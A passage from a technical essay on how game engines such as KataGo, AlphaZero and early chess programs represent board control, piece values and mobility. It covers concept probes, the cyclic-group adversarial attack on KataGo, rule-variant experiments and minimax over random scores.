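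Tomlin and colleagues took their concepts from people's comments on Go games. They collected 10,000 games that volunteer teachers had annotated move by move. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, from which they took the 30 most common Go terms, along with 60 ordinary words as controls. They then trained linear probes on each layer of both networks to predict from a position whether its comment contained a given word. They also wrote explicit rules for four patterns: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, with capture threatened at every step.

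A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives some of the results.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
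| Wall | Line of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Point | A place on the board, or the score | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The rule-based patterns were much easier to read from the two networks, averaging 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. Comments don't reliably describe the board. Teachers often don't mention an atari or an eye because both players can see it, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game.

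Probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the Go terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the later layers encode abstractions closer to the ideas in the comments. A more modest explanation is that the probes could be detecting which feature of the position currently matters, rather than a general concept of atari. A teacher mentions an atari when it is important to the next move, and the later layers of a policy network help select that move. The probes in AlphaZero's chess network were tested on Stockfish's evaluation terms, which apply to every position whether or not they matter there. This may be why the chess terms were easiest to detect around the middle of the network.

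The two networks' scores across all the words have a correlation of 0.97. The imitation network was trained only to predict moves, yet the same terms can be read from it almost as accurately. Reading a concept from the self-play network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it because it helps to win, since learning to predict strong players' moves is enough to produce it. Part of the correlation must come from the words themselves, because a vague word is hard to predict from any network.

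The results also reveal more about tactics than about control. Eyes and cuts affect whether groups live, but Tomlin and colleagues wrote no rule for influence, which they considered too vague. The study therefore doesn't establish that a network trained only on game results represents which player will own each point. Training a probe to predict final ownership from ELF OpenGo's activations would test this directly, because finished games provide the correct answers.

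### Ownership maps as a measuring instrument

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's ownership map to measure what they call tension, the degree to which unsettled parts of a position depend on one another.

A Go position can be represented as a network in which each chain of stones and each contested area is a node. The links are measured by adding a stone for the player to move at a random empty point, running KataGo again and recording how much the forecast ownership around each node changes. Two nodes have a strong link if their forecasts tend to change together, whether towards the same player or towards opposite players. Distance weakens the link, and the number of liberties and the size of contested areas also affect it.

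The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. For two nodes joined by a link of strength w, the tension is w. For three nodes all linked to each other with strength w, it is 2w. Tension therefore rises when many parts of the board depend on one another.

Among human players, tension falls as skill increases, but in professional games from 1980 to 2026 it rose. It began rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled at a higher level than before. Recent professionals come close to the tension level of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine that learned by self-play.

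Tension describes both sides' prospects together rather than one player's options, and Cerioli and colleagues found it largely independent of who is winning. For most of the game, random play produces more tension than any of the strategic players do, because random moves leave many weak groups. Tension is therefore not good evidence that strong engines value keeping their options open, or that professionals have copied them. Strong players may accept tension only as a side effect of good moves elsewhere.

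### The cyclic-group attack

All these uses of ownership maps depend on the network evaluating control correctly. It usually does, but Wang and colleagues found a type of position in which KataGo fails badly. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the weights and made only legal moves.

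Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained a new adversary, which exploited a different weakness. It starts a small group and induces KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses the game when the ring is captured.

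For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its winning chance at above 99 per cent. This estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search. With search, the outcome depends on the number of visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, it won 72 per cent of 50 games.

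The adversary otherwise plays poorly. It ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it. People can also carry out the attack themselves. An expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones.

More search helps, but it is hard to tell from win rates whether KataGo judges the rings better or just builds fewer of them. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions from lost games, each at the last moment when KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at its original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. They repeated the test with five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

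### How far defences have helped

KataGo's training began to include positions with cyclic groups in December 2022. These made up 0.08 per cent of the self-play games at first, and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a defended network from May 2023, it began to win again with a slightly different cyclic group.

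In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest with newer networks. The table combines results from the two studies with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the second study.

| KataGo network | Cyclic positions in training | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No | 4,096 | 97.3% |
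| 2022 | No | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Yes | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Yes | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Yes | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Yes | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Yes | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows show that each defence worked against known attacks but failed against a new one. They don't show that KataGo became weaker between 2023 and 2024, because the researchers trained a new adversary for each defended network, with different amounts of computation.

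Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary won 42 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had not taken part in the rounds, was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

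In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because there are too many possible cyclic positions for training examples to cover.

### A counting error or a misjudgement of control

KataGo's failure seems to come from its training. The network learned from self-play to judge which groups are alive, and hence who controls which parts of the board, but large rings in danger of capture are very rare in those games. Both sides also use the same network, so neither tries to capture a ring that it wrongly rates as safe, and the error goes uncorrected. The adversary wins by leading the game into positions that the network misjudges.

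Wu has proposed a more specific cause, which *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also mentions. KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works when a chain of stones branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. Most layers of KataGo's network pass information only between nearby points, so the network could count liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This total stops at the end of each branch in a branching chain, but in a loop it can return to its starting point, where the same liberties are added again. KataGo might then count 16 liberties for a ring that has 8, and evaluate the ring as certain to outlast an attacking chain with 10.

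An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the loop itself matters. They compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the loop in one and broke it in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same activations in a similar way.

A liberty count is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the interview, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails for groups that form loops. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false and won't keep the group alive. But two apparently false eyes can keep a group alive if the group forms a loop through both. A network that had learned this rule would misjudge some loops even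 if it counted liberties perfectly.

Tseng and colleagues found that networks trained to defend against ring attacks often remain vulnerable to new ones that vary the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. People find all the versions about equally easy to handle. If training had repaired a single faulty counting procedure, the repair should have carried over to the new rings. Training may instead have added exceptions for particular rings and left the old procedure in place.

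They also used self-play to train a transformer, in which every layer can combine information from the whole board. A cyclic adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on passing information from neighbour to neighbour, although a transformer could still learn a similar shortcut.

Another attack makes KataGo misjudge control without a ring of stones for it to miscount. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well than the cyclic attacks against deeper search.

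Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, come closest to observing the misjudgement itself. They trained two networks on human games, one with only local layers and the other with a mix of local and transformer layers. Both had an output that forecast the owner of each point, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. In 24 games with cyclic groups, the mean squared error of the ownership forecasts for those groups was 2.58 for the local network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A forecast of 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of 1, so the local network tended to assign the groups to the wrong player, while the mixed network did about as well as if it had always forecast 0.

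In games that started with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the local network 70.4 per cent of the time and the mixed network 23.9 per cent of the time. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the experience with KataGo suggests that a new one would win more often. The mixed network was also better at predicting the outcome of ladders, so it may simply be better at following long chains of stones.

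The two explanations are compatible, because a wrong count of liberties or eyes would lead to a wrong judgement of control. In both, KataGo fails because it misjudges the facts of the position, whereas Leela missed winning moves in the chess puzzles because it favoured safe play. No similar preference has been found in KataGo, whose estimate of its winning chances stays high until the ring is nearly lost. The attack is good evidence that KataGo relies on stored judgements about who controls what, but much weaker evidence that it gives control any weight beyond its effect on winning, because a program that only maximised its chance of winning would also ignore a ring that seemed safe.

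## How piece values and mobility change with the rules

Training the same program under different rules tests whether the values it learns for pieces and mobility depend only on how much they help it win. The evidence is good for pieces but more limited for mobility, where most of it comes from programs whose designers supplied the mobility score.

### Learning piece values from wins and losses

Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, a thesis completed in 1999, describes work with Don Beal on programs that learned what chess and shogi pieces are worth. The chess program judged a position by piece counts alone:

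v = w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ

All five weights started at 1, so a queen counted the same as a pawn. The program converted v into a predicted chance of winning, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), and played against itself. It used minimax search to a fixed depth, followed any captures beyond that depth, and chose at random among moves that were equal in material.

The weights changed by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the one after it. For the knight, the change at step t is

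Δw_N = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …), with gₜ = Pₜ (1 − Pₜ) ΔNₜ

Here g measures how strongly the prediction depends on the knight's weight, α is the learning rate (0.05) and λ (0.95) makes earlier positions count for less. The last "prediction" of a game is its actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

If one side is ahead by only a knight just before the game ends, and the knight's weight is 1, its predicted chance of winning is 0.731. Ignoring earlier positions, a win raises the weight by 0.05 × 0.269 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.0026, and a loss lowers it by 0.0072. Without draws, these changes balance when the side with the extra knight wins 73.1 per cent of the time, and the weight rises if it wins more often. The formula has no bias towards positive weights, so under rules where an extra knight usually lost the game, the same procedure would make the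 knight's weight negative.

Smith ran the experiment five times at each search depth. The table gives average values in pawns for four of the six depths.

| Search depth | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 1.86 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 7.26 |
| 4 plies | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| 5 plies | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 |
| 6 plies | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 |

Values from odd depths are lower, probably because an evaluation is biased for or against whichever side moves next. At every depth, the learned values beat the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 in matches between otherwise identical programs, scoring between 54 and 63 per cent.

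When the program chose its moves at random, it had learned nothing useful after 10,000 games. With very shallow searches, it learned slowly and erratically. Smith's explanation is that a side that was ahead in material played too badly to win. An extra rook is worth little to a player who can't use it, so a learned value reflects the player's skill as well as the rules.

In shogi, players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own. The rook and bishop move as they do in chess, but with a four-ply search the program valued the rook at about eight pawns and the bishop at about six. These values are higher than in chess partly because a shogi pawn is weaker than a chess pawn.

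A promoted shogi pawn has the same mobility as a gold general because it moves the same way. But an opponent who captures the promoted pawn gets only a pawn to use, while one who captures a gold general gets a gold general. Smith therefore expected the promoted pawn to be worth more. The learned values matched this expectation at search depths of two and four plies, but not at one and three. Promoted pieces were probably too rare in the games for their values to settle.

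These programs are a clearer example of compiled instrumental valuation than Leela's preference for safe moves. They store the weights as numbers, use them directly to choose moves, and learned their sizes from wins and losses. But Beal and Smith decided in advance that only pieces could have values, so the experiment can't show whether a program would learn to value mobility without being set up to do so.

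### AlphaZero under nine sets of rules

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on standard chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule change. They then had each version play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. They estimated piece values by fitting a tanh model to the results of these games. Later researchers used the same kind of model to estimate piece values from the value network.

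Piece values changed most in the four variants that give pawns extra moves. The table also includes the one variant that takes pawn moves away.

| Variant | What pawns can do | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Two squares on the first move only | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Pawn one square | Never two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawn-back | Also one square backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
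| Semi-torpedo | Two squares from the third rank too | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Also one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The other pieces move as before in all these variants, and their values relative to each other change much less than their values in pawns. A queen is worth 3.1 knights in standard chess and 3.3 in Pawn-sideways. The pawn's value changes most, rising from a third of a knight to more than half a knight.

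In Torpedo, a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way is hard to stop, and in 28.7 per cent of games a pawn promoted with a two-square move. Semi-torpedo gives pawns only part of that speed. In Pawn-back, a pawn can retreat to cover squares it has left weak, so advancing it is less risky. In Pawn-sideways, sideways pawn moves make up 11.4 per cent of all moves. Players can keep rebuilding their pawn formations, so no pawn weakness is permanent.

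The value of a pawn doesn't simply follow its mobility, however. When pawns could never move two squares, the knight, bishop and rook were estimated to be worth slightly fewer pawns than in standard chess, even though less mobile pawns should be worth less relative to other pieces. Each pawn loses only one option, and Tomašev and colleagues give no margins of error for the piece values, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

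The model predicts game results, so it measures what the pieces were worth in AlphaZero's games and doesn't directly measure how the network valued them. The estimates would have shifted even if the network had kept treating pawns as it does in standard chess. The network probably didn't, because its value head was trained on results like these. AlphaZero also often exchanges a knight or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways, which fits the new values. This is good evidence that its treatment of material depends on what wins, though a network that worked out the worth of each exchange from scratch would play the same way.

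Two of the other variants have more to do with mobility. In one, a player who stalemates the opponent wins, so leaving the opponent without a legal move is no longer the mistake it was for Shannon's formula. Stalemate decided 37.2 per cent of AlphaZero's decisive games, but this figure overstates the rule's effect because AlphaZero could have given checkmate instead in some of them. Tomašev and colleagues did not measure whether the network learned to value restricting the opponent more. Kramnik, who assessed the games, found that the rule mostly affected certain endgames, so any such change may be limited to them.

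In Self-capture chess, players can take their own pieces, for instance to open a line for a rook, which trades material directly for mobility. AlphaZero made self-captures in 52.5 per cent of games but in only 0.7 per cent of moves, and 86.9 per cent of the pieces it captured this way were pawns. A program with a strong general preference for open lines would presumably have made more self-captures.

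Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how many 20-ply openings are plausible under AlphaZero's policy network, and found about 2.6 trillion in standard chess. Torpedo adds legal moves but has only 1.3 trillion plausible openings, because its games are sharper and fewer moves are good enough to play. Pawn one square removes legal moves and has about 82,000 trillion. Pawn-sideways adds legal moves, as Torpedo does, but has many more plausible openings than standard chess. The number of legal moves is therefore a poor guide to how many plausible moves a player has.

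### What a piece is worth in one position

A piece's value also varies between positions under the same rules. Tang and colleagues define it as Stockfish's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation with that piece removed. They calculated about 12 million such values from grandmaster games played in 2023 and trained networks to predict them. A network that received only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 0.78 pawns on average, while one that also received the whole board was wrong by 0.65.

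In one example, Black has a bishop on g7 in two different games. White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block the first bishop, and the better network values it at 4.5 pawns. It values the second, which has an open diagonal and takes part in an attack, at 9.5. The simpler network values both at 5.4. In another position, White's pawns on a2 and h2 are worth much less than White's other pawns, because losing either one would open a file for a rook, and the added mobility would offset part of the lost material.

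Averaged over all positions, the method values a knight at 3.29 pawns, a bishop at 3.54, a rook at 3.77 and a queen at only 5.14. Tang and colleagues suspect that the rook and queen values are low because Stockfish's scores reflect the chance of winning. Once a player has lost a knight's worth of material, further losses change that chance less and less. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a pawn counts 0.2, the other pieces have their textbook values relative to it, and tanh compresses the total, then removing a knight, rook or queen from a level position lowers the score 2.7, 3.9 or 4.8 times as much as removing a pawn.

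If material matters only because it helps a side win, its returns should diminish in this way. But Stockfish's developers calibrate its scores to winning chances, so the pattern may partly reflect their choice of scale.

### Mobility in hundreds of other games

If engines learn whatever helps them win, they should value mobility only in games where it is useful. Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021), in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, measured how widely mobility is useful. They chose 695 games with at least two players, alternating turns and no hidden information from Ludii, a system that can play hundreds of traditional board games from formal descriptions of their rules.

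The programs searched two plies ahead and evaluated positions with a single heuristic, such as the number of pieces or legal moves. Each heuristic also had a reversed version, which preferred fewer pieces or moves. The programs played one another in every game. "Influence" here means the number of legal moves with different destinations, not the influence of stones in Go.

| Heuristic | Win rate when more is better | Win rate when less is better | Games where "more" was the sole best | Games where "less" was the sole best |
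|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 62.1% | 39.9% | 181 | 12 |
| Mobility | 57.8% | 43.6% | 65 | 13 |
| Influence | 57.6% | 44.7% | 53 | 6 |

A program that gave every position the same score won 48.5 per cent of the time. Preferring mobility therefore helps on average, though less than preferring material. The opponents included all the reversed heuristics, many of them bad, which made it easier to score above 50 per cent.

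In 13 games, preferring to have fewer moves available beat every other heuristic. Some of these results may be due to chance, since a heuristic could play each set of opponents as few as ten times. Stephenson and colleagues report only totals and don't name the games in which more mobility did harm.

A game's rules help to predict which heuristic works. Stephenson and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of the rules and tested it on games left out of its training. The heuristics it picked won 71.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.1 per cent for always using material. This supports the idea that the value of pieces and moves depends on the game. However, people wrote these heuristics, so the study doesn't show what a program would learn.

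Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, did train programs by self-play, and in some of them made mobility part of the reward. Ordinarily, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. With the mobility signal, a finished game is worth

M₁ / M₂ if the first player wins, and −M₂ / M₁ if the second player wins

where M₁ and M₂ are the average numbers of moves available to each player per turn. If the first player averaged 30 moves and the second 20, a first-player win is worth 1.5 and a loss −0.67. Another signal gave more credit for quick wins and slow defeats. The table shows how often programs trained on each signal won against programs trained on the others.

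| Game | Result only | Mobility | Quick wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 55.6% | 43.1% |
| Lines of Action | 50.9% | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Clobber | 43.7% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Breakthrough | 39.0% | 43.9% | 69.5% |
| Santorini | 42.7% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Othello | 49.8% | 18.5% | 50.1% |

The mobility signal did better than the plain result in six of the seven games, though the difference in Santorini was negligible. In Clobber and Amazons, a player who can't move loses, so mobility is close to the goal. Some of the benefit probably comes from feedback that is more detailed than a win or a loss, since the signal for quick wins, which ignores mobility, did even better in five games.

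The collapse in Othello is harder to explain, because strong Othello players do try to keep more good moves available than their opponents. One possible cause is the reward. Suppose a program can choose between a 75 per cent chance of winning with equal mobility and a 60 per cent chance with the 30-to-20 advantage. The average rewards are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 and 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.63, so the program chooses the less likely win. Every win still scores higher than any loss, but the reward also depends on mobility, so maximizing it can lower the chance of winning.

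### Antichess

In antichess, also known as suicide chess or losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, captures are compulsory, the king is an ordinary piece, and there is no check or castling. Under the international rules, a player who has no legal move also wins. Standard valuations of material and mobility would therefore mislead an engine, at least near the end of the game.

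Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) used self-play to learn piece values for this game and two other variants: atomic chess, where captures destroy the surrounding pieces, and crazyhouse, where captured pieces change sides as in shogi. The learned values differed greatly from those of standard chess and generally beat the values from earlier programs. Droste and Fürnkranz used an established learning method, so the difference must come largely from the rules. They call the values "in several ways surprising", which suggests that reversing the standard values is not enough. In this game, a player needs to lose pieces, but the opponent can only take them with pieces that are in position to do so.

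In losing chess, players try to lose their pieces and must capture when they can, so material and mobility work differently than in standard chess. Watkins, in *Losing Chess*, completed a proof that White wins against any defence after 1.e3. One line on the *Losing Chess* project page begins 1.e3 b6 2.a4 e6 3.Ra3, which offers Black a rook. Black would have 31 legal moves here in standard chess, but compulsory capture leaves only one, taking the rook with the bishop. The sacrifice brings White closer to losing all its pieces and also decides Black's next move.

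Having few moves is dangerous for most of an antichess game, because the opponent can force the player to make a series of captures. Once a player has almost no pieces left, having few moves can help, because a player with no legal moves wins under the international rules, so neither a fixed bonus nor a fixed penalty for mobility would suit the whole game.

Watkins's proof needed neither, because it followed the lines to known results with a search program and tables of solved endgames. *Antichess*, an account of later computations, reports that White can win in fewer than 80 moves, even under the rule that declares a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. An engine that can't calculate that far still has to estimate who is winning, and its estimates would test mobility better than the nine AlphaZero variants do. Researchers could train AlphaZero on antichess and repeat the regression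 of its value output on material, mobility and other terms, separately for each stage of the game. If mobility matters only as a means to winning, its weight should be positive while forced captures are the main danger and turn negative near the end.

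## Why search over random scores favours mobility

Search can produce a preference for mobility even when neither a programmer nor training has given the program a weight for it. A chess program that looks several plies ahead and scores the resulting positions with random numbers tends to choose moves that leave it many options and its opponent few. Its choices can therefore look as if it had a stored value for mobility.

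### Random scores against zeros

Beal and Smith (1994) discovered that search over random scores favours mobility and reported it in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, which Smith's thesis reprints with the full match results. Their test program searched every line to a fixed depth, gave the position at the end of each line a random score, and chose its move by minimax.

Beal and Smith matched the test program against an opponent that searched to the same depth and could also recognise finished games, but scored every unfinished position as zero. Most of the time all the opponent's moves tied, and it picked one at random. When a forced mate was in range, it played or avoided it just as the test program did. An opponent that simply picked any legal move at random would have made the comparison unfair, because a program that searches three plies can see a checkmate in two moves and play it, even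 if its scores are meaningless.

The experiments ignored draws by repetition and the 50-move rule, stopped games after 200 moves, and awarded those games to the side with more material. Fewer than 5 per cent of games searched to two plies or more lasted that long, and in most of those one side led by at least five pawns' worth of material.

Two further pairs of programs counted material first. One program in each pair used the score

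1000 × material balance + a random number from 0 to 999

while its opponent used the material balance alone. The random number could therefore only decide between lines that were equal in material. The programs in the last pair also followed captures to their end before counting. The table gives the random-scoring program's share of the points, with a draw as half a point.

| Search depth | Random scores only | Material, then random | Material after captures, then random |
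|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 plies | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 plies | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 plies | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 plies | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

Each match had 1,000 games, except at five plies, where the middle pair played 600 and the others 200. Every score from two plies onwards is more than three standard errors above 50 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

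No match tested a deep random search against a shallow one, so the evidence that the random program gets stronger with depth is only indirect. The zero-scoring program finds more checkmates when it searches deeper, so it should not get weaker. A growing lead over it therefore suggests that the random program improves.

Random numbers still helped in the material pairs, where both programs counted material. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that they win through extra material alone, which could happen because a queen has many moves, so a program that tends to keep its options open will also tend to keep its queen. The drop to 63.7 per cent at five plies probably comes from stopping the search in the middle of exchanges, which makes the material count swing widely. The program that resolved captures first had no such drop.

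### How extremes reward options

Beal and Smith attributed the effect to mobility. They inferred this from how minimax works and did not count the legal moves in the games. The inference is easy to check with small examples. Suppose every score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and high scores are good for the program.

At one ply, each move leads to one score, so every move is equally likely to score highest. This agrees with the even results in the first row of the table.

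At two plies, the opponent moves last and picks the reply with the lowest score. Suppose one move leaves the opponent 2 replies and another leaves 4. The lowest of the six scores is equally likely to belong to any reply, so it comes after the second move with probability 4/6. The second move is then worth less, and the program plays the first. The move that leaves 2 replies therefore wins with probability

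4 / (2 + 4) = 2/3

At three plies, the program moves last and picks the highest score. Suppose the opponent's reply is forced in both cases, and the program then has 6 follow-ups after one move and 3 after the other. The highest of the nine scores comes after the first move with probability

6 / (6 + 3) = 2/3

Minimax over random scores therefore favours moves that leave the opponent fewer options and the program more. The preference for the program's own options appears only when the search reaches the third ply, because a two-ply search stops before the program's next move.

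The preference comes from taking the lowest and highest scores. If the program averaged the scores after each move instead, it would be equally likely to choose either move in each example. Averages of many scores vary less than averages of a few, but they are as likely to fall above one half as below it.

The scores must also vary enough for extra moves to matter. If they could only be 0 or 1, a player with 10 moves would almost always have one that scored 1, and another 90 moves would add almost nothing. In the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Robert Hyatt reports that reducing the range to 32 values in his engine Crafty made no noticeable difference, but with only a handful of values its play became practically random.

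The same thread contains a dispute over how well such programs play. Hyatt put Crafty with random scores at a rating of about 1800. Daniel Shawul made the scores in his own engine random, and it scored only 4 points in 300 games against a program called TSCP. Part of the difference may be that Hyatt had switched off several shortcuts that skip parts of the search and depend on meaningful scores, while Shawul had changed only the evaluation. Crafty's rating also reflects any checkmates its search found. Beal and Smith themselves call such play extremely weak compared with that of programs using even simple chess knowledge.

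### The domination theorem

An analysis of deeper searches has to combine the two effects. *The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) proved that they work together when one move is at least as good as another in both respects at every level.

Suppose White is choosing between two moves. The first dominates the second if, at every later level of the search, Black has no more choices after the first move than after the second, and White has no fewer. By the domination theorem, the first move is then at least as likely to get the better score, and strictly more likely if the number of choices differs at any level.

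The proof assumes that the tree of continuations after each move is level-regular, which means all positions at the same level have the same number of moves. Different first moves may lead to different trees. Final positions receive whole-number scores from 1 to some maximum, all equally likely. Unlike Beal and Smith, Levene and Fenner score checkmates at random too, so a deeper search gains nothing from reaching the end of the game.

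In their three-ply example, the first move leaves Black 2 replies, each followed by 3 White moves. The second leaves Black 3 replies, each followed by 2 White moves. If the only scores are 1 and 2, the probabilities are as follows.

- After the first move, White can reach a 2 from any one reply with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Black picks the worse of two replies for White, so the move is worth 2 with probability (7/8)² = 49/64.
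- After the second move, the same reasoning gives (3/4)³ = 27/64.
- The first move is best or tied for best unless it is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. That leaves 1 − (15/64 × 27/64) = 3691/4096.
- For the second move, the result is 1 − (37/64 × 49/64) = 2283/4096.

The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because both include ties, which occur in 1,878 of the 4,096 possible assignments of scores. A program that broke ties by tossing a coin would play the first move about 67 per cent of the time.

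Levene and Fenner then change the second move so that it leaves Black 1 reply and White 2 follow-ups. Neither move dominates, because the second now gives both players fewer choices than the first. With two possible scores, the first move is slightly more likely to be best or tied for best, by 211/256 to 207/256. With three, the second move is more likely to be, by 4802/6561 to 4562/6561, and this remains true for every larger number of possible scores.

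Ties disappear if scores can be any number between 0 and 1. The chance that a move with q replies and m follow-ups to each is worth at most x is then

1 − (1 − xᵐ)^q

The next table uses this formula to compare three alternatives with Levene and Fenner's first move, which has 2 replies and 3 follow-ups to each. The last alternative isn't level-regular, so its two replies need separate terms.

| Alternative move | Final positions, first move and alternative | Chance that the first move wins |
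|---|---|---|
| 3 replies, 2 follow-ups to each | 6 and 6 | 74.5% |
| 1 reply, 2 follow-ups | 6 and 2 | 45.0% |
| 2 replies, with 1 follow-up to one and 5 to the other | 6 and 6 | 68.1% |

The total number of final positions is therefore a poor guide to which move the program favours. In the first row the totals are equal, but the program strongly favours one move. In the second row it favours the move with a third as many final positions, because that move restricts the opponent more.

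The last row shows why level-regularity matters. White has three follow-ups on average after either move, but after the alternative Black tends to choose the reply that leaves White only one. Levene and Fenner consider it reasonable to approximate a game tree with a level-regular one, using the average number of moves at each level. Chess trees are often not level-regular, since a check can leave a player with two legal moves while other lines at the same depth leave thirty.

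The theorem also compares two moves within one search, so it doesn't show that deeper searches play better. A move that dominates at three plies may not do so at five. To get a result about depth, Levene and Fenner assume that every move is either good or bad, and that good moves lead to much more choice for White and much less for Black at the added levels. Under these assumptions, a search at least two plies deeper wins more often than it loses if there are enough possible scores.

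This preference for mobility depends on positions having different numbers of moves. If every position had the same number, the random program would not favour any move. The first mathematical models of minimax assumed equal numbers of moves, and they predicted that deeper search would make evaluations worse. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, concludes that his own early model failed because it ignored the tendency of neighbouring positions in real games to have similar values. Levene and Fenner suspect that the assumption of equal numbers of moves was also partly responsible.

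### Whether mobile moves win

The domination theorem is about which moves a program will choose, not whether those moves are good. For move quality, Levene and Fenner add a separate mobility assumption: a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts the player's own later choices. Beal and Smith's program beat its opponent because this assumption is roughly true of chess.

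Mobility might help a player simply because each extra legal move is another chance to have a winning one. Suppose each legal move in a position had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a winning move. A player with 20 moves would have at least one winning move 64 per cent of the time, and a player with 40 moves would have one 87 per cent of the time. Real chess moves aren't independent, since ten moves that ignore the same threat usually all fail for the same reason, so extra moves help less than in this calculation.

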